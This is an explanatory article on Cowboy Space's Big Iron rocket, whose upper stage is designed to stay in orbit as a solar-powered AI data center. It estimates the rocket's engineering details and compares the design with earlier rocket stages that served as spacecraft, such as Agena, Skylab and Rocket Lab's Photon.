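# Big Iron, the Cowboy Space rocket whose upper stage becomes a data-center satellite

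## What Cowboy Space announced, and why it is building its own rocket

Big Iron is a two-stage rocket that Cowboy Space, an American start-up, unveiled on 26 October 2026. The company wants the first stage to land after each flight, as the first stage of SpaceX's Falcon 9 does. The second stage would itself be a satellite, whereas most rockets release a separate one. It would stay in orbit, unfold solar panels and run as a data center for artificial intelligence, with about one megawatt of electrical power, several times what the International Space Station's solar arrays produce. Cowboy Space has asked for a US license to operate up to 20,000 of these satellites, a constellation it calls Stampede. The company is aiming for a first launch at the end of 2028.

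### Stages, orbits and data centers in space

A rocket has to carry its own propellant, and early in the flight most of its effort goes into lifting propellant that it will only burn later. Engineers measure what a rocket can do by its delta-v, the total change of speed it can give itself. The rocket equation ties delta-v to mass:

delta-v = exhaust speed × ln (mass at the start ÷ mass at the end)

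Reaching a low orbit takes a delta-v of roughly 9.4 kilometers per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Engines that burn methane with liquid oxygen, as Big Iron's will, expel their exhaust at about 3.5 kilometers per second. At those speeds, a single-stage rocket would have to weigh nearly fifteen times as much on the pad as in orbit. About 93% of its launch weight would be propellant, and tanks and engines would make up nearly all of the remaining 7%.

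This is why rockets have stages. The first stage supplies part of the speed and then drops away, so the upper stage doesn't have to carry its empty tanks. If each stage supplies half of the speed, each needs to burn down only to about a quarter of its starting weight, which for the first stage includes the loaded upper stage. This matters for Big Iron because every kilogram of the upper stage's dry mass (its mass without propellant) reaches orbital speed and so displaces a kilogram of payload, while a kilogram on the first stage displaces only a fraction of that because it drops off partway.

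In an ordinary mission, launch-then-deploy for short, the first stage burns for two or three minutes and separates. The upper stage then lights its engine, sheds the nose cone that has protected the satellite from the air, and some minutes later reaches orbit, where it releases the satellite. From then on the satellite depends on its own satellite bus, the structure, solar panels, radiators and thrusters that carry, power, cool and steer the payload. The upper stage also has a structure, tanks, pressurized gas and steering, but these have no further use once the satellite is released. Operators either bring the stage down to burn up or vent its leftover propellant and leave it in orbit. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the usual second stage as a single-use module that floats off once its cargo has gone. SpaceX hopes to land the upper stage of Starship, its new giant rocket, and fly it again.

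Cowboy Space wants to keep the rocket's upper stage in orbit and use it as a data-center satellite. Data Center Frontier's *Cowboy Space and the Case for Orbital AI Data Centers* contrasts this single vehicle, which stays up and does the computing, with a rocket that deploys a separate computing payload. Designing a stage from the start to serve as the satellite too is an old idea. Universe Magazine's *Cowboys chipped in for a rocket to launch AI into orbit* compares Cowboy Space's design with Explorer 1, the first American satellite, which was essentially the last stage of its rocket with instruments inside.

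An orbital data center is a satellite whose payload is solar-powered computing hardware. It receives requests and returns results by radio or laser. Its backers want to avoid the wait for electricity on the ground. Cowboy Space says large US data centers in some markets wait five to seven years for a grid connection, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Cowboy Space's Big Iron Turns a Rocket's Upper Stage* (2026). SpaceX also plans orbital data centers, named Starmind, at roughly 250 kilowatts each, and the start-up Starcloud intends to launch its own on Starship, according to isstracker.pl's *Cowboy raises $275 million to build rockets*.

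Cowboy Space has chosen a dawn-dusk orbit, which provides steadier sunlight than most. A satellite a few hundred kilometers up circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, and in many orbits it spends more than a third of that time in shadow. A dawn-dusk orbit passes near the poles and follows the line between day and night, so the Sun is always off to one side. If the orbit kept a fixed orientation among the stars, it would cut through the night side after three months, because the Earth moves round the Sun. At the right height and tilt, the pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge prevents this by turning the plane of the orbit just under one degree a day, the rate at which the Earth goes round the Sun. Engineers call any orbit with this property sun-synchronous.

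In a dawn-dusk orbit, sunlight is almost continuous apart from short eclipses during part of the year at low altitudes, so the satellite needs far less battery and its expensive chips do not sit idle for a third of the time. However, the same rocket lifts less to a sun-synchronous orbit like this one than to the easier low orbits that launch companies usually quote, because a launch toward the poles does not get the push from the Earth's rotation that an eastward launch gets.

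### From power beaming to rockets

Baiju Bhatt, a co-founder of the share-trading app Robinhood, started Cowboy Space in 2024 under the name Aetherflux. The start-up was originally developing lasers to beam power from space to Earth, as Reim describes in *Cowboy Space To Build Launch Vehicles, Orbiting AI Data Centers*. According to Payload's *Aetherflux Rebrands, Pivots Business—and Raises $275M*, its first outside investment, a $50 million round, was for a constellation of small satellites that would collect sunlight and send it down as infrared light.

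In May 2026 Aetherflux became Cowboy Space Corporation and raised $275 million at a valuation of $2 billion. Index Ventures led the round, joined by Breakthrough Energy Ventures, Construct Capital and IVP. *Cowboy Raises $275M and Files for 20,000 Orbital Data Centers* (Warfield, 2026) reported that the company filed its license application three days after closing the round. Collecting solar power in orbit remained part of the plan, but Bhatt told Payload that most of the business would shift to a launch vehicle and computing in space.

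Cowboy Space has nevertheless put a power-beaming test in orbit first. Reason-1, a satellite that will try to send power to the ground by laser, launched on 1 October 2026 on a Falcon 9 shared with other customers' satellites. Reason-2, due in 2027, will run GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, for commercial and government customers. Its work will include processing weather data for NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. Neither satellite tests turning a rocket stage into a data-center satellite.

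Bhatt told Payload that designing its own rocket would let the company fit it to the combined upper stage and data center, and that owning the rocket would guarantee access to space while launch capacity is strained. He said the rocket was "a critical piece we have to invest in and own" to build at scale with some control over the economics.

The integrated design is the stronger of the two reasons. A company with an ordinary satellite can wait for the launch market to recover, but Cowboy Space cannot easily put its satellite on another company's rocket, because the satellite is itself a rocket's upper stage. Once the company chose this design, it needed a launch vehicle built around that stage, whatever the price or supply of other launches.

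### What the company said in October

In May, Bhatt had said it was too early for finer details. The company gave many of them on 26 October at Big Sky Rising, an event in Palo Alto. Woodburn (2026) interviewed Joseph Yaffe, the chief operating officer and chief legal officer, for *Cowboy Space Reveals Big Iron Data Center Rocket*, which gives the fullest set of figures. The stainless steel rocket is 86 meters long and sized to travel by road. Its first stage has nine engines, named Clydesdale after the draft horse. Each produces 300,000 pounds of thrust, for a total of 2.7 million pounds, over 1.5 times the thrust of a Falcon 9 at liftoff.

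Yaffe argued that the design would save weight. A small satellite full of GPUs needs radiators, which shed heat as infrared radiation, and its builder has to launch that metal in addition to the rocket's own. "You're paying for that same metal twice to lift it into space," Yaffe said. On Big Iron, the skin of the upper stage would double as the radiator, the ammonia propellant would also be the coolant, and the nitrogen that pressurizes the stage would also push out the solar wings.

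Wall (2026), in *Cowboy Space unveils 'Big Iron' rocket to launch 20,000 AI data centers*, puts the first flight in late 2028, and Aviation Week's *Cowboy Space Details 'Big Iron' Launcher Plans* puts it before the end of that year. The table compares the October figures with those from around the time of the May funding round. All of them are design targets, not measurements.

| | October 2026 | Source | May 2026 | Source |
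|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 86 m | Woodburn; Wall | — | — |
| First-stage engines | Nine, at 300,000 lb of thrust each | Woodburn | — | — |
| Mass (differs) | More than 15,000 kg carried to sun-synchronous orbit | Woodburn | 20,000 to 25,000 kg per satellite | Universe Magazine |
| Size when deployed | 132 by 73 m | Woodburn | — | — |
| Power | About 1 MW | Nexithon Technologies | 1 MW | Payload |
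| Computing hardware (differs) | Five racks of Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs | Woodburn | About 800 GPUs | Universe Magazine |
| First flight | Late 2028 | Wall | No earlier than the end of 2028 | Payload |

The masses are the hardest figures to reconcile, and much of the case for the design depends on how they are read. If both describe the complete satellite, it may have lost between a quarter and two fifths of its weight in five months. But the May figure is the weight of a satellite, while the October figure is the rocket's payload capacity. If the 15,000 kilograms exclude the stage's own tanks and engines, the two figures could be consistent, leaving 5,000 to 10,000 kilograms for the stage.

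The computing hardware may have changed a lot or not at all. Nvidia's standard Vera Rubin rack for data centers on the ground holds 72 GPUs, so five racks would hold 360, less than half the May figure. But each GPU is a package of two large chips, and people in the industry have sometimes counted each chip as a GPU. By that count, five racks would hold 720, which is close to 800. Cowboy Space may also pack its racks differently for space. SiliconANGLE reported in May that the system builds on a module Nvidia modified for orbit.

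The one-megawatt figure has not changed, but sources differ on what it measures. Universe Magazine reports that each satellite generates one megawatt, while Nexithon Technologies gives about one megawatt for the payload. A satellite also needs electricity for pumps, steering and communications, so one that generates a megawatt has somewhat less than that for its chips.

### The shortage of launches

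The launch squeeze that Bhatt mentioned in May has since worsened. SpaceX accounted for 85% of US launches in 2025, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Space Force Scrambles as SpaceX Retires Its Major Rocket* (2026). It is now phasing out the Falcon 9 to make way for Starship. *A New Era for Space Launch?* (Dominik, 2026) reports that customers can no longer book Falcon 9 flights beyond the end of 2028. *Rolling their own* (Foust, 2026) reports that the phase-out starts with shared flights and will soon extend to all commercial missions. Reason-1 reached orbit on a shared flight, so Cowboy Space is among the customers that have to find another way to reach orbit.

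Starship is not yet a replacement. By late October it had flown fourteen times and had put payloads into orbit once. On its fifteenth flight, in mid-November, SpaceX caught the returning upper stage at the launch site for the first time but failed to catch the booster. It has yet to fly any Starship upper stage twice. Further progress may not help other satellite operators much. Foust describes a growing belief in the industry that SpaceX will use Starship mainly for its own missions. SpaceX has not announced such a policy, but Cowboy Space has particular reason to worry about the possibility, since it would be buying launches from a direct competitor in orbital computing.

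The other two large American rockets are out of action. Blue Origin's New Glenn has not flown since an explosion on its launch pad in May, and its return has slipped to early 2027. On the flight before the explosion, an upper-stage fault left a customer's satellite in an orbit too low to recover from. United Launch Alliance's Vulcan failed in mid-November on its first mission in nine months. United Launch Alliance said the anomaly occurred ten minutes into the flight, though Foust notes that telemetry suggests trouble earlier, during the first-stage burn. The failure leaves customers with one fewer option, but it came almost three weeks after the Big Iron event and so played no part in Cowboy Space's decision.

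The launch shortage is real, but it supports the case for Big Iron only if it lasts beyond 2028. Big Iron will not fly before the end of that year even if everything goes to plan, and by then New Glenn and Vulcan could both be back in regular service. According to Universe Magazine, the shortage is expected to last because most rocket companies will use their vehicles for their own payloads and leave little room for commercial customers. The plans for Starship are consistent with that expectation.

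AST SpaceMobile, which builds satellites that connect directly to ordinary mobile phones, has also decided to build its own rocket. On 6 November it announced Blacklift, which it says could begin launches as soon as 2028. Cowboy Space is developing its own engine, while AST SpaceMobile is getting its engines from Firefly Aerospace, an established launch company, in a $1.3 billion deal: $800 million for a license to build the engines, $250 million for the engines of the first three rockets and $250 million for engineering help. The license alone costs almost three times the $275 million that Cowboy Space raised in May. The comparison is rough, because licensing an engine and designing one are different kinds of expense, but it suggests that Cowboy Space will need more money to develop its rocket. Foust suspects that both companies may be underestimating the task.

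AST SpaceMobile also has other ways to launch its satellites. A Falcon 9 can carry three at a time and a New Glenn up to eight, while Blacklift would carry five. If Blacklift runs late, the company can keep buying whatever launches it finds, whereas a delay to Big Iron would also delay Stampede.

### Big Iron Express

Cowboy Space hopes to make money from the launch shortage as well as escape it. It is offering flights, under the name Big Iron Express, to outside customers whose payloads need up to a megawatt of power for computing or other uses. "Launch capacity is at a premium right now, if available at all," Yaffe told Woodburn. Nexithon Technologies notes that this income would be valuable while Cowboy Space is still building its own constellation.

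The megawatt of power makes the offer different from an ordinary launch and closer to what the satellite industry calls a hosted payload, where a customer supplies an instrument and rents room and electricity on someone else's satellite. That could suit a company that has computing hardware but doesn't want to build a spacecraft. It is less clearly suited to the customers stranded by the Falcon 9 phase-out, most of whom have complete satellites with their own solar panels and need a rocket to put those satellites in the right orbit.

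Government agencies are harder to sell to for now. Yaffe said they "want to see a completed rocket", and by October the company had tested only part of one engine.

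## From liftoff to working satellite, step by step

Cowboy Space has given the thrust of Big Iron's first stage and the size of the finished satellite. It has said less about the steps in between, many of which have to be inferred from how rockets and satellites generally work. An ordinary upper stage works for a few hours at most, but Big Iron's would have to last five years. That is the operational lifetime given in the company's application to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellites, according to New Space Economy's *Cowboy Space Seeks FCC Approval for Stampede Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

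### Liftoff and the first stage

The nine Clydesdale engines burn liquid methane with liquid oxygen. Methane leaves less soot in an engine than the kerosene that Falcon 9 burns, which makes the engine easier to reuse. It is also much denser than liquid hydrogen, so it needs smaller tanks. Methane boils at −161°C and oxygen at −183°C, close enough that the two tanks can share a wall with little insulation.

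The Clydesdale would be a medium-sized engine. United Launch Alliance (ULA) lists 550,000 pounds of thrust for each of the two methane engines on its Vulcan rocket. Stoke Space, a start-up developing the reusable Nova rocket, lists just over 700,000 pounds for seven methane engines together, or about 100,000 each.

Nine engines, each with 300,000 pounds (1.33 meganewtons) of thrust, produce 12.0 meganewtons together. To lift off, the rocket has to weigh less than that. Most large rockets leave the pad with a thrust-to-weight ratio between 1.2 and 1.5.

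liftoff mass = thrust ÷ (thrust-to-weight ratio × 9.81 m/s²)

Big Iron could weigh about 940 tonnes at a thrust-to-weight ratio of 1.3, 1,020 tonnes at 1.2, or 875 tonnes at 1.4. A Falcon 9 weighs about 550 tonnes. These figures assume that each engine's 300,000 pounds of thrust is measured at sea level. If it is measured in a vacuum, where engines push harder, Big Iron's mass would be about a tenth lower. At full thrust, the nine engines would burn about 3.6 tonnes of propellant every second.

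If one engine failed just after liftoff, the thrust-to-weight ratio would drop from 1.3 to about 1.16. The rocket would keep climbing but might not have enough propellant to reach the planned orbit. A failed stage separation or upper-stage ignition would end the mission, as on any rocket.

The first stage then has to come back. A Falcon 9 booster turns around, relights some of its engines to slow down before it reaches thick air, and lands on one engine. Having nine engines suits this method because a nearly empty stage needs only a small part of its liftoff thrust. If Big Iron's empty first stage weighed 50 tonnes, a single Clydesdale at full power would produce more than twice the thrust needed to hold it up, so the engine would have to throttle down or light at exactly the right moment. A crash would destroy the booster but not the satellite, which would already be on its way to orbit.

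The company did not yet have a launch site in June. In slides for the FCC, Yaffe (2026) listed securing a pad among the goals for the following twelve months. The site will need a clear path toward one of the poles.

### The burn to orbit

Cowboy Space has asked for dawn-dusk orbits between 700 and 1,000 kilometers up, according to the FCC's *Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026). Rockets usually reach such heights in two burns. The upper stage could first enter an orbit that ranges from about 200 to 850 kilometers up, coast for about 47 minutes to the high point, and then fire again, adding about 180 meters per second to make the orbit circular.

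The second burn requires the engine to restart in weightlessness, when the propellant may have drifted away from the tank outlets. Small thrusters normally push the stage forward first to settle the propellant. If the restart failed, air resistance at the low point of its orbit would bring the stage down unless its thrusters could raise the orbit.

The satellite may do part of the climb to its final orbit itself. New Space Economy reports that Cowboy Space wants authority to operate its satellites before they reach their final orbits, and that its planned radio links would cover orbit raising. If so, the satellite would need propulsion that still works after its main engine has finished firing.

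### Which engine, and what the ammonia does

Neither Woodburn nor Yaffe's June slides identify the upper-stage engine or its main propellant. The upper stage need not burn the same fuel as the first. Stoke Space's Nova, for example, burns methane in its first stage and hydrogen in its second. The only public clue is Woodburn's mention of an "ammonia propellant" that doubles as coolant.

The main engine could burn ammonia. The X-15, an American rocket plane of the 1960s, burned it with liquid oxygen, and on Big Iron any fuel left after the burn could go straight into the cooling pipes. But ammonia gives a slower exhaust than methane. If the upper stage has to supply 5.7 kilometers per second, a drop in exhaust speed from 3.6 to 3.3 kilometers per second would make the loaded stage about 15% heavier for the same mass in orbit. Cowboy Space would also have to develop a second engine for a different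 fuel, which fits poorly with Woodburn's report that the company chose proven designs to move fast and keep costs down.

The other possibility is that ammonia feeds small thrusters while the main engine burns methane. That engine might be a Clydesdale with a larger nozzle, as Falcon 9's upper stage uses a version of its first-stage engine. An orbital data center needs thrusters for many tasks. Starcloud lists orbit raising, holding position, avoiding collisions and a final descent into the atmosphere in its own FCC filing. Liquid methane and oxygen are hard to store for years because they boil away, whereas ammonia stays liquid at room temperature under about ten atmospheres of pressure.

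Ammonia thrusters could also use the satellite's electricity. In 1999 the US Air Force tested a 26-kilowatt ammonia arcjet, which heats the gas with an electric arc, on a satellite named ARGOS. The exhaust left the thruster at about 7.7 kilometers per second, more than twice as fast as a methane engine's. At that speed, a 20-tonne satellite would need about 750 kilograms of ammonia to climb from 300 to 850 kilometers. One arcjet would take about five weeks, but a megawatt of power could run dozens. The ARGOS arcjet ran for only about half an hour in total, so longer use would still need testing.

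Thrusters are more likely, given the cost of a second large engine and the years of maneuvering ahead. But any ammonia they expelled would no longer be available for cooling, so the satellite would need a reserve that the thrusters could not use.

### Leftover propellant

Some propellant always remains when the main engine shuts down, because running the pumps dry would destroy them. Sunlight then warms the tanks, the liquid boils and the pressure rises. Leftover propellant has burst many old upper stages, in some cases years after launch.

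An FCC form for satellite applicants lists the usual end-of-life steps for a spacecraft, which are to use up the remaining fuel, leave the fuel valves open and vent anything under pressure. Big Iron's upper stage would have to do much of this at the start of its working life. It would have to get rid of its methane and oxygen, if those are the main propellants, but keep the ammonia and some of the nitrogen.

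The safest course is to vent the tanks before unfolding the wings, because escaping gas pushes on the stage like a weak rocket and can set it spinning, which could bend or break wings that are already open. A valve that stuck shut could end the mission, because the tank might burst and it is part of the same vehicle as the data center. In launch-then-deploy, the satellite has left by the time its upper stage might burst. New Space Economy reports that the company has promised failsafe mechanisms on all propellant tanks.

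### Unfolding the wings with nitrogen

As an engine drains a tank, gas has to fill the empty space. Otherwise the pumps would not get a steady supply of liquid, and the thin tank walls could buckle. Big Iron's upper stage uses nitrogen, presumably from high-pressure bottles. Many rockets use helium, which weighs one seventh as much for the same volume and pressure. Nitrogen also dissolves in liquid oxygen, so the stage has to carry extra to make up for the loss. But nitrogen is cheap, and some would remain in the bottles after the burn.

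Cowboy Space says this nitrogen will deploy the solar wings, but the mechanism is not public. The gas could drive pistons, extend a telescoping mast, or inflate a flat, rolled-up tube that straightens as it fills. In each case, the force equals the pressure times the area it acts on. At one atmosphere, a tube 20 centimeters wide would push with about 3,200 newtons, roughly the weight of 320 kilograms on Earth. A tenth of that pressure might be enough, because the gas would only have to overcome friction and the stiffness of the folds, without air resistance or weight.

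The wings need very little gas. Yaffe's June slides show wings 60 meters long, and a tube of that length and 20 centimeters wide would hold about 2 kilograms of nitrogen at one atmosphere. Reusing the gas therefore saves almost no mass. Leaving out electric motors or a separate set of gas bottles would save more.

Engineers have used gas to open structures in space since 1960, when NASA's Echo 1 balloon inflated to a diameter of 30 meters. The closest precedent in size is NASA's 1996 Inflatable Antenna Experiment, which used nitrogen to extend three 28-meter struts and a dish from a small spacecraft. The struts reached their full length but moved in ways engineers had not predicted, and the dish did not inflate fully. In 2017 the small British-built satellite InflateSail extended a mast with nitrogen, but the mast was only about a meter long.

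These flights show that gas can extend a long structure in a vacuum. They are weaker evidence that gas can smoothly extend one that is pulling out a blanket of fragile solar cells, or that the structure will stay stiff for years. A tube that relies on pressure goes limp when a tiny meteoroid punctures it, so Big Iron's wings would need a latch or a material that hardens after unfolding.

The International Space Station's large original wings extend on motor-driven masts, which can stop and reverse when something catches. One still tore in 2007, and an astronaut repaired it on a spacewalk. Nobody could make such a repair on a Stampede satellite. If neither wing opened, the batteries would run down and the mission would end. If only one opened, the satellite might survive with half its power, but it would be lopsided and harder to steer.

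### Filling the cooling loop

Once the satellite has power, it can fill its cooling pipes with ammonia, which carries heat from the computers to the skin. If the skin is also the wall of the propellant tanks, it starts out far below ammonia's freezing point of −78°C and has to warm up before any ammonia enters, or the pipes could block.

The pipes also have to survive the flight. Stainless steel shrinks by almost 0.3% when it cools from room temperature to that of liquid oxygen, or nearly 3 centimeters over a 10-meter tank. Pipes fixed to the tank wall would have to shrink with it during fueling, withstand the vibration of launch, and stretch again in orbit. A large leak would end the mission, because the computers cannot run without cooling. Valves that divide the loop into sections could limit the loss.

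### Pointing at the Sun

The wings then have to keep facing the Sun, which is easier in a dawn-dusk orbit than in most others. If the wings lie in the plane of the orbit, the satellite can turn once per orbit to keep the same end toward the Earth while the wings still roughly face the Sun. The wings also travel edge-on through the thin air, which keeps drag low.

Because the Earth's axis and the orbit are both tilted, the Sun is about 32 degrees away from the ideal direction for such wings at the worst time of year. Wings that never tilted would then lose about 15% of their power. Tilting them recovers some of that power but lets gravity twist the satellite, because the Earth pulls slightly harder on its nearer parts. On a structure 132 meters across, spinning wheels or thrusters would have to counter that twist on every orbit.

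A pointing error of 10 degrees reduces the solar wings' power by only 1.5%. A complete loss of control is the dangerous failure, because the satellite would tumble and its batteries would drain.

### Starting the computers

The computers turn on last, preferably one rack at a time so the power and cooling systems can adjust. By then they have been through the noise and shaking of launch, bolted into the rocket stage. Yaffe's June slides show 792 GPUs per satellite, exactly eleven standard racks, which suggests the five racks announced in October reflect a change in the design.

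Yaffe also listed the checks done before a data center on Earth opens, including running the GPUs at full load, looking for liquid leaks and testing sudden changes in power. A satellite would need similar checks by remote control, with no technician there to make repairs. Still, the slides list the time to operation as weeks, compared with years for a data center on the ground.

A few failed GPUs would reduce income without ending the mission. Reason-2, the test satellite due in 2027, should show how radiation affects the chips. But it will run them in intervals, so it will not test continuous operation near a megawatt.

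### Laser links

Via Satellite's *Cowboy Space Files for 20,000-Satellite Constellation for Data Center Services* (2026) reported that Stampede would rely mainly on laser links between satellites to receive jobs and return results. Yaffe's slides also include laser links to the ground. The satellites would use radio during their first days in orbit and in emergencies. New Space Economy reports radio channels of 1 to 10 megahertz for commands and status reports. If the lasers failed, Cowboy Space could probably still steer the satellite by radio but would have little computing to sell.

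Lasers need much finer aim than radio antennas. The license application allows an antenna pointing error of 0.1 degrees, or 1.7 kilometers at a distance of 1,000 kilometers. An infrared beam typical of laser communications, sent through a 10-centimeter telescope, would be only about 40 meters wide at that distance. It therefore has to be aimed nearly a hundred times more accurately, from a satellite with running pumps and long wings that flex. Small steering mirrors can correct for some of this motion.

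The first satellite would also have no others to relay its data. Yaffe stated in the application that Stampede could begin commercial service with a single satellite, according to SpaceNews' *Cowboy files plans for up to 20,000 orbital data centers*. At 850 kilometers, that satellite would be in view of any one ground station for about 15 minutes at a time, and clouds could block the beam. Long jobs with small inputs and outputs could still run, but a chatbot that must answer within seconds could not run reliably without more satellites or another company's relay network.

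Cowboy Space already has some of the laser equipment. Yaffe's slides describe a space-qualified laser of more than 1.3 kilowatts, finished in 2025, and 10- and 20-centimeter telescopes built in-house. Reason-1 is now testing the company's ability to aim a laser at the ground. In late October Yaffe told Woodburn that testing had turned up "zero red flags" so far and that the first attempt to beam power would probably come within weeks.

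## Earlier rocket stages that served as spacecraft

Other rocket stages have kept working as spacecraft after their engines shut down, as Big Iron's upper stage would. Since 1958, they have carried radio relays, spy cameras and scientific experiments. Most worked for days or weeks and drew less power than a hair dryer.

### An Atlas missile as a radio relay

On 18 December 1958 the US Air Force put an Atlas missile into orbit, except for its two booster engines, which it dropped during ascent. The missile carried Project SCORE, the first communications satellite, which recorded messages from the ground and played them back. Drew Ex Machina's *Vintage Micro The Talking Atlas* (2014) puts the mass in orbit at 3,970 kilograms, including 68 kilograms of radio equipment. To save weight, engineers had left out the hardware that would normally separate the nose cone from the missile.

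The radios sat in two pods on the sides of the Atlas missile. Part of the missile had just held liquid oxygen, so the engineers insulated the radio housings from the missile to keep them between 4 and 49°C. Big Iron would instead connect its computers to the stage's skin through cooling pipes.

SCORE had no solar panels. Its two transmitters put out about eight watts each, and its receivers listened for commands only a tenth of the time to save the batteries. One of the two radio sets failed on the first orbit when its tape recorder jammed. The other worked for 12 days, until its battery ran out, and the Atlas fell back into the atmosphere three weeks later.

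The Air Force did not repeat the experiment. The flight was partly a publicity stunt, as Drew Ex Machina notes, and less than 2% of the mass in orbit was useful payload. Adding a small upper stage to the Atlas made better use of the rocket.

### Agena, the closest precedent

Lockheed designed the Agena upper stage for WS-117L, the US military's first reconnaissance satellite program, so it was meant for satellite work from the start. According to Outzen, historian of the National Reconnaissance Office (the US spy satellite agency), Agena controlled and stabilized several families of spy satellites, including the photographic satellites CORONA and GAMBIT.

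On a CORONA flight, the Agena stage fired its engine to reach orbit and stayed attached to the camera. It had to keep the camera pointed at the ground, at a time when most satellites spun to stay stable. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold* describes how sensors on the stage found the Earth's horizon and small jets of cold gas corrected its attitude. On battery power, the first successful flights lasted about a day and the last ones nearly three weeks. That was long enough, because a mission ended when the camera ran out of film.

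Agena's propellants stay liquid at room temperature, so its engine could restart after days in orbit. The crew of Gemini 8 docked with an Agena in March 1966, as the Cape Canaveral Space Force Museum recounts. After the astronauts returned to Earth, ground controllers fired its engine several more times. A stage that burned methane and liquid oxygen could not restart after nearly as long in orbit.

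With solar panels, Agenas could last much longer. Two missile-warning satellites built on the stage worked for about a year in 1966 and 1967. But electrical faults ended two other flights early. In 1965 an Agena carried a small nuclear reactor that generated more than 500 watts, but a fault in the Agena's electrical system shut the reactor down after 43 days, and it never restarted.

In 1978 NASA used an Agena to power and point Seasat, a satellite that studied the oceans by radar. Seasat failed after 105 days, when the rotating contacts that carried current from its solar panels short-circuited. NASA's review board found that managers had treated the Agena as proven equipment and didn't examine it closely enough, although parts of it, including those contacts, were new. Cowboy Space could make the same mistake with parts that have worked well on rockets, where they only have to last a few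 hours.

*Lockheed RM-81 Agena* lists 365 launches of the stage between January 1959 and February 1987. Many served as ordinary upper stages and released their payloads, including probes to the Moon and planets. Agena's reconnaissance work declined as satellites that sent their pictures by radio replaced those that returned film. The newer satellites stayed in orbit for years and had their own power and steering.

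### Skylab and the used fuel tank

In the mid-1960s NASA planned to turn a used S-IVB, the hydrogen-burning upper stage of its Saturn rockets, into a space station. The stage would burn its propellant on the way to orbit. Astronauts arriving on another rocket would then enter the empty hydrogen tank and fit it out as a laboratory. Engineers called this the "wet workshop" because the tank would launch filled with liquid fuel.

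American Spacecraft's *Years of Uncertainty, 1967-1969*, a chapter of NASA's history of Skylab, describes how the plan grew more complicated. Anything installed in the tank before launch had to survive liquid hydrogen at −253°C. The insulation inside the tank was a fire hazard, so the stage's builder decided to cover it with aluminum foil. The experiments had to travel in a separate compartment, and the crew would have spent much of the first four days moving them into the tank. Extra floors, walls and experiments added weight, and the experiments needed so much power that engineers added two sets of solar panels.

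NASA's center in Houston wanted a smaller laboratory that technicians could assemble and test on the ground. In November 1967 its managers asked how anyone could test the wet workshop properly before launch, and what the mission would be worth if the crew could not enter the tank. Robert Gilruth, the center's director, blamed the difficulty of making the stage habitable on "the compromises necessary to convert a liquid hydrogen tank." The Huntsville center, which was developing the workshop, replied that engineers could solve these problems with enough effort. NASA's leadership agreed and kept the wet workshop.

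NASA abandoned the wet workshop when a Saturn V became available. The wet workshop had to fly on the smaller Saturn IB, which could lift an S-IVB to orbit only by burning the stage's own propellant. A Saturn V could lift an already outfitted S-IVB, with weight to spare for sturdier parts that needed less testing. On 22 July 1969, two days after the first Moon landing, NASA ordered its centers to switch to this "dry workshop". Leland Belew, who managed the project in Huntsville, still believed his team could have made the wet version work, but he acknowledged that the change removed "very substantial" problems with using the S-IVB as a propulsive stage.

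NASA had therefore found no fatal flaw in the combined design. It dropped the design once it had enough lifting capacity to do without it. If Starship becomes cheap and available to other companies, Cowboy Space could have a similar reason to drop the combined design of Big Iron.

Skylab launched on 14 May 1973. Crews lived in its hydrogen tank for a total of 171 days, and its solar panels were supposed to supply more than 20 kilowatts in full sunlight. But a thin aluminum shield on the outside of the tank tore off within seconds of launch, as NASA (2023) records in its Skylab chronology. The shield was meant to lie flat against the tank during the ascent and then rise about 13 centimeters to stop small meteoroids and help control the temperature, but air got underneath and ripped it away. Skylab also lost one of the workshop's two solar wings that day, and its crews had to put up a sunshade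 to cool the station.

Big Iron would combine features of both workshops. Technicians would install its computers on the ground, where they could test them, and nobody would have to enter a tank. But unlike the dry workshop, the stage would hold propellant and fire its engine. Any folded wings or cooling pipes on the outside would have to survive the same kind of airstream that destroyed Skylab's shield.

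### Photon and POEM

Rocket Lab revived the idea as a commercial product. Its Electron rocket, which launches small satellites, has a kick stage, a small extra stage that places them in their exact orbits. In 2019 the company announced Photon, a version of the kick stage that would keep working as a satellite. Foust explains in *Photons and phosphine* that Photon was aimed at customers who did not want to develop their own satellite bus.

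The first Photon, named First Light, flew in August 2020. Burghardt reports in *Rocket Lab Debuts Photon Satellite* that it released a customer's satellite before switching to satellite mode. According to MBIE's *Permitting Decision Summary* for the New Zealand government's permit, the flight's purpose was to test new systems for power management, temperature control and attitude control. A kick stage has only simple versions of these systems because it operates so briefly.

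Photon weighs 200 to 300 kilograms, according to Rocket Lab. A round solar panel 1.2 meters across, the width of the Electron rocket, would produce about 400 watts in full sunlight. In 2022, a more powerful Photon spent six days raising its orbit before sending CAPSTONE, a small NASA probe, toward the Moon.

Rocket Lab now sells other spacecraft alongside Photon. One of them, Lightning, is a separate satellite bus that does not double as a rocket stage. It is designed to supply 3 kilowatts and last more than 12 years in low orbit. So the company with the most commercial experience of converted stages chose a conventional design for higher power and a longer life. This is partly because its Electron rocket can lift only about 300 kilograms, a limit Big Iron would not have.

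India's space agency, ISRO, takes a cheaper approach by attaching experiments to the fourth stage of its PSLV rocket, which would otherwise become debris. It calls the result POEM. According to ISRO's *POEM-4 in PSLV-C60 / SpaDeX Mission* (2024), the experiments can run for up to three months.

POEM-4 launched on 30 December 2024 with 24 payloads. After the rocket released its main satellites, the stage restarted its engine to descend to 350 kilometers and vented its leftover fuel (ISRO, 2025). It stayed in orbit for 95 days. A start-up sent up an AI model and ran it on board, so a spent rocket stage has already been used for computing, though on a tiny scale. POEM-1, an earlier version, had about 150 watts of power from solar cells fixed around the propellant tank, according to Wikipedia.

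Attitude control has been one of POEM's limits. Earlier versions turned using gas jets, which stop working when the gas runs out. POEM-4 also had reaction wheels, electric flywheels that turn the platform without using gas. Using both added at least 45 days to its life in orbit, according to ISRO's *POEM Completed 1000 Orbits in Space* (2025). Big Iron would have plenty of electricity for such wheels, but it would be harder to turn because it would be much larger than the PSLV's fourth stage, which is only 3 meters long.

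POEM costs ISRO little because the stage is going to orbit anyway, but it can fly only when the PSLV does. Problems with the rocket's third stage caused two missions to fail, in May 2025 and January 2026. ISRO tested a strengthened third stage on 12 November 2026 but gave no date for the next flight, according to Jspace News' *ISRO completes static test of strengthened PSLV third stage* (2026).

### What is old and what would be new

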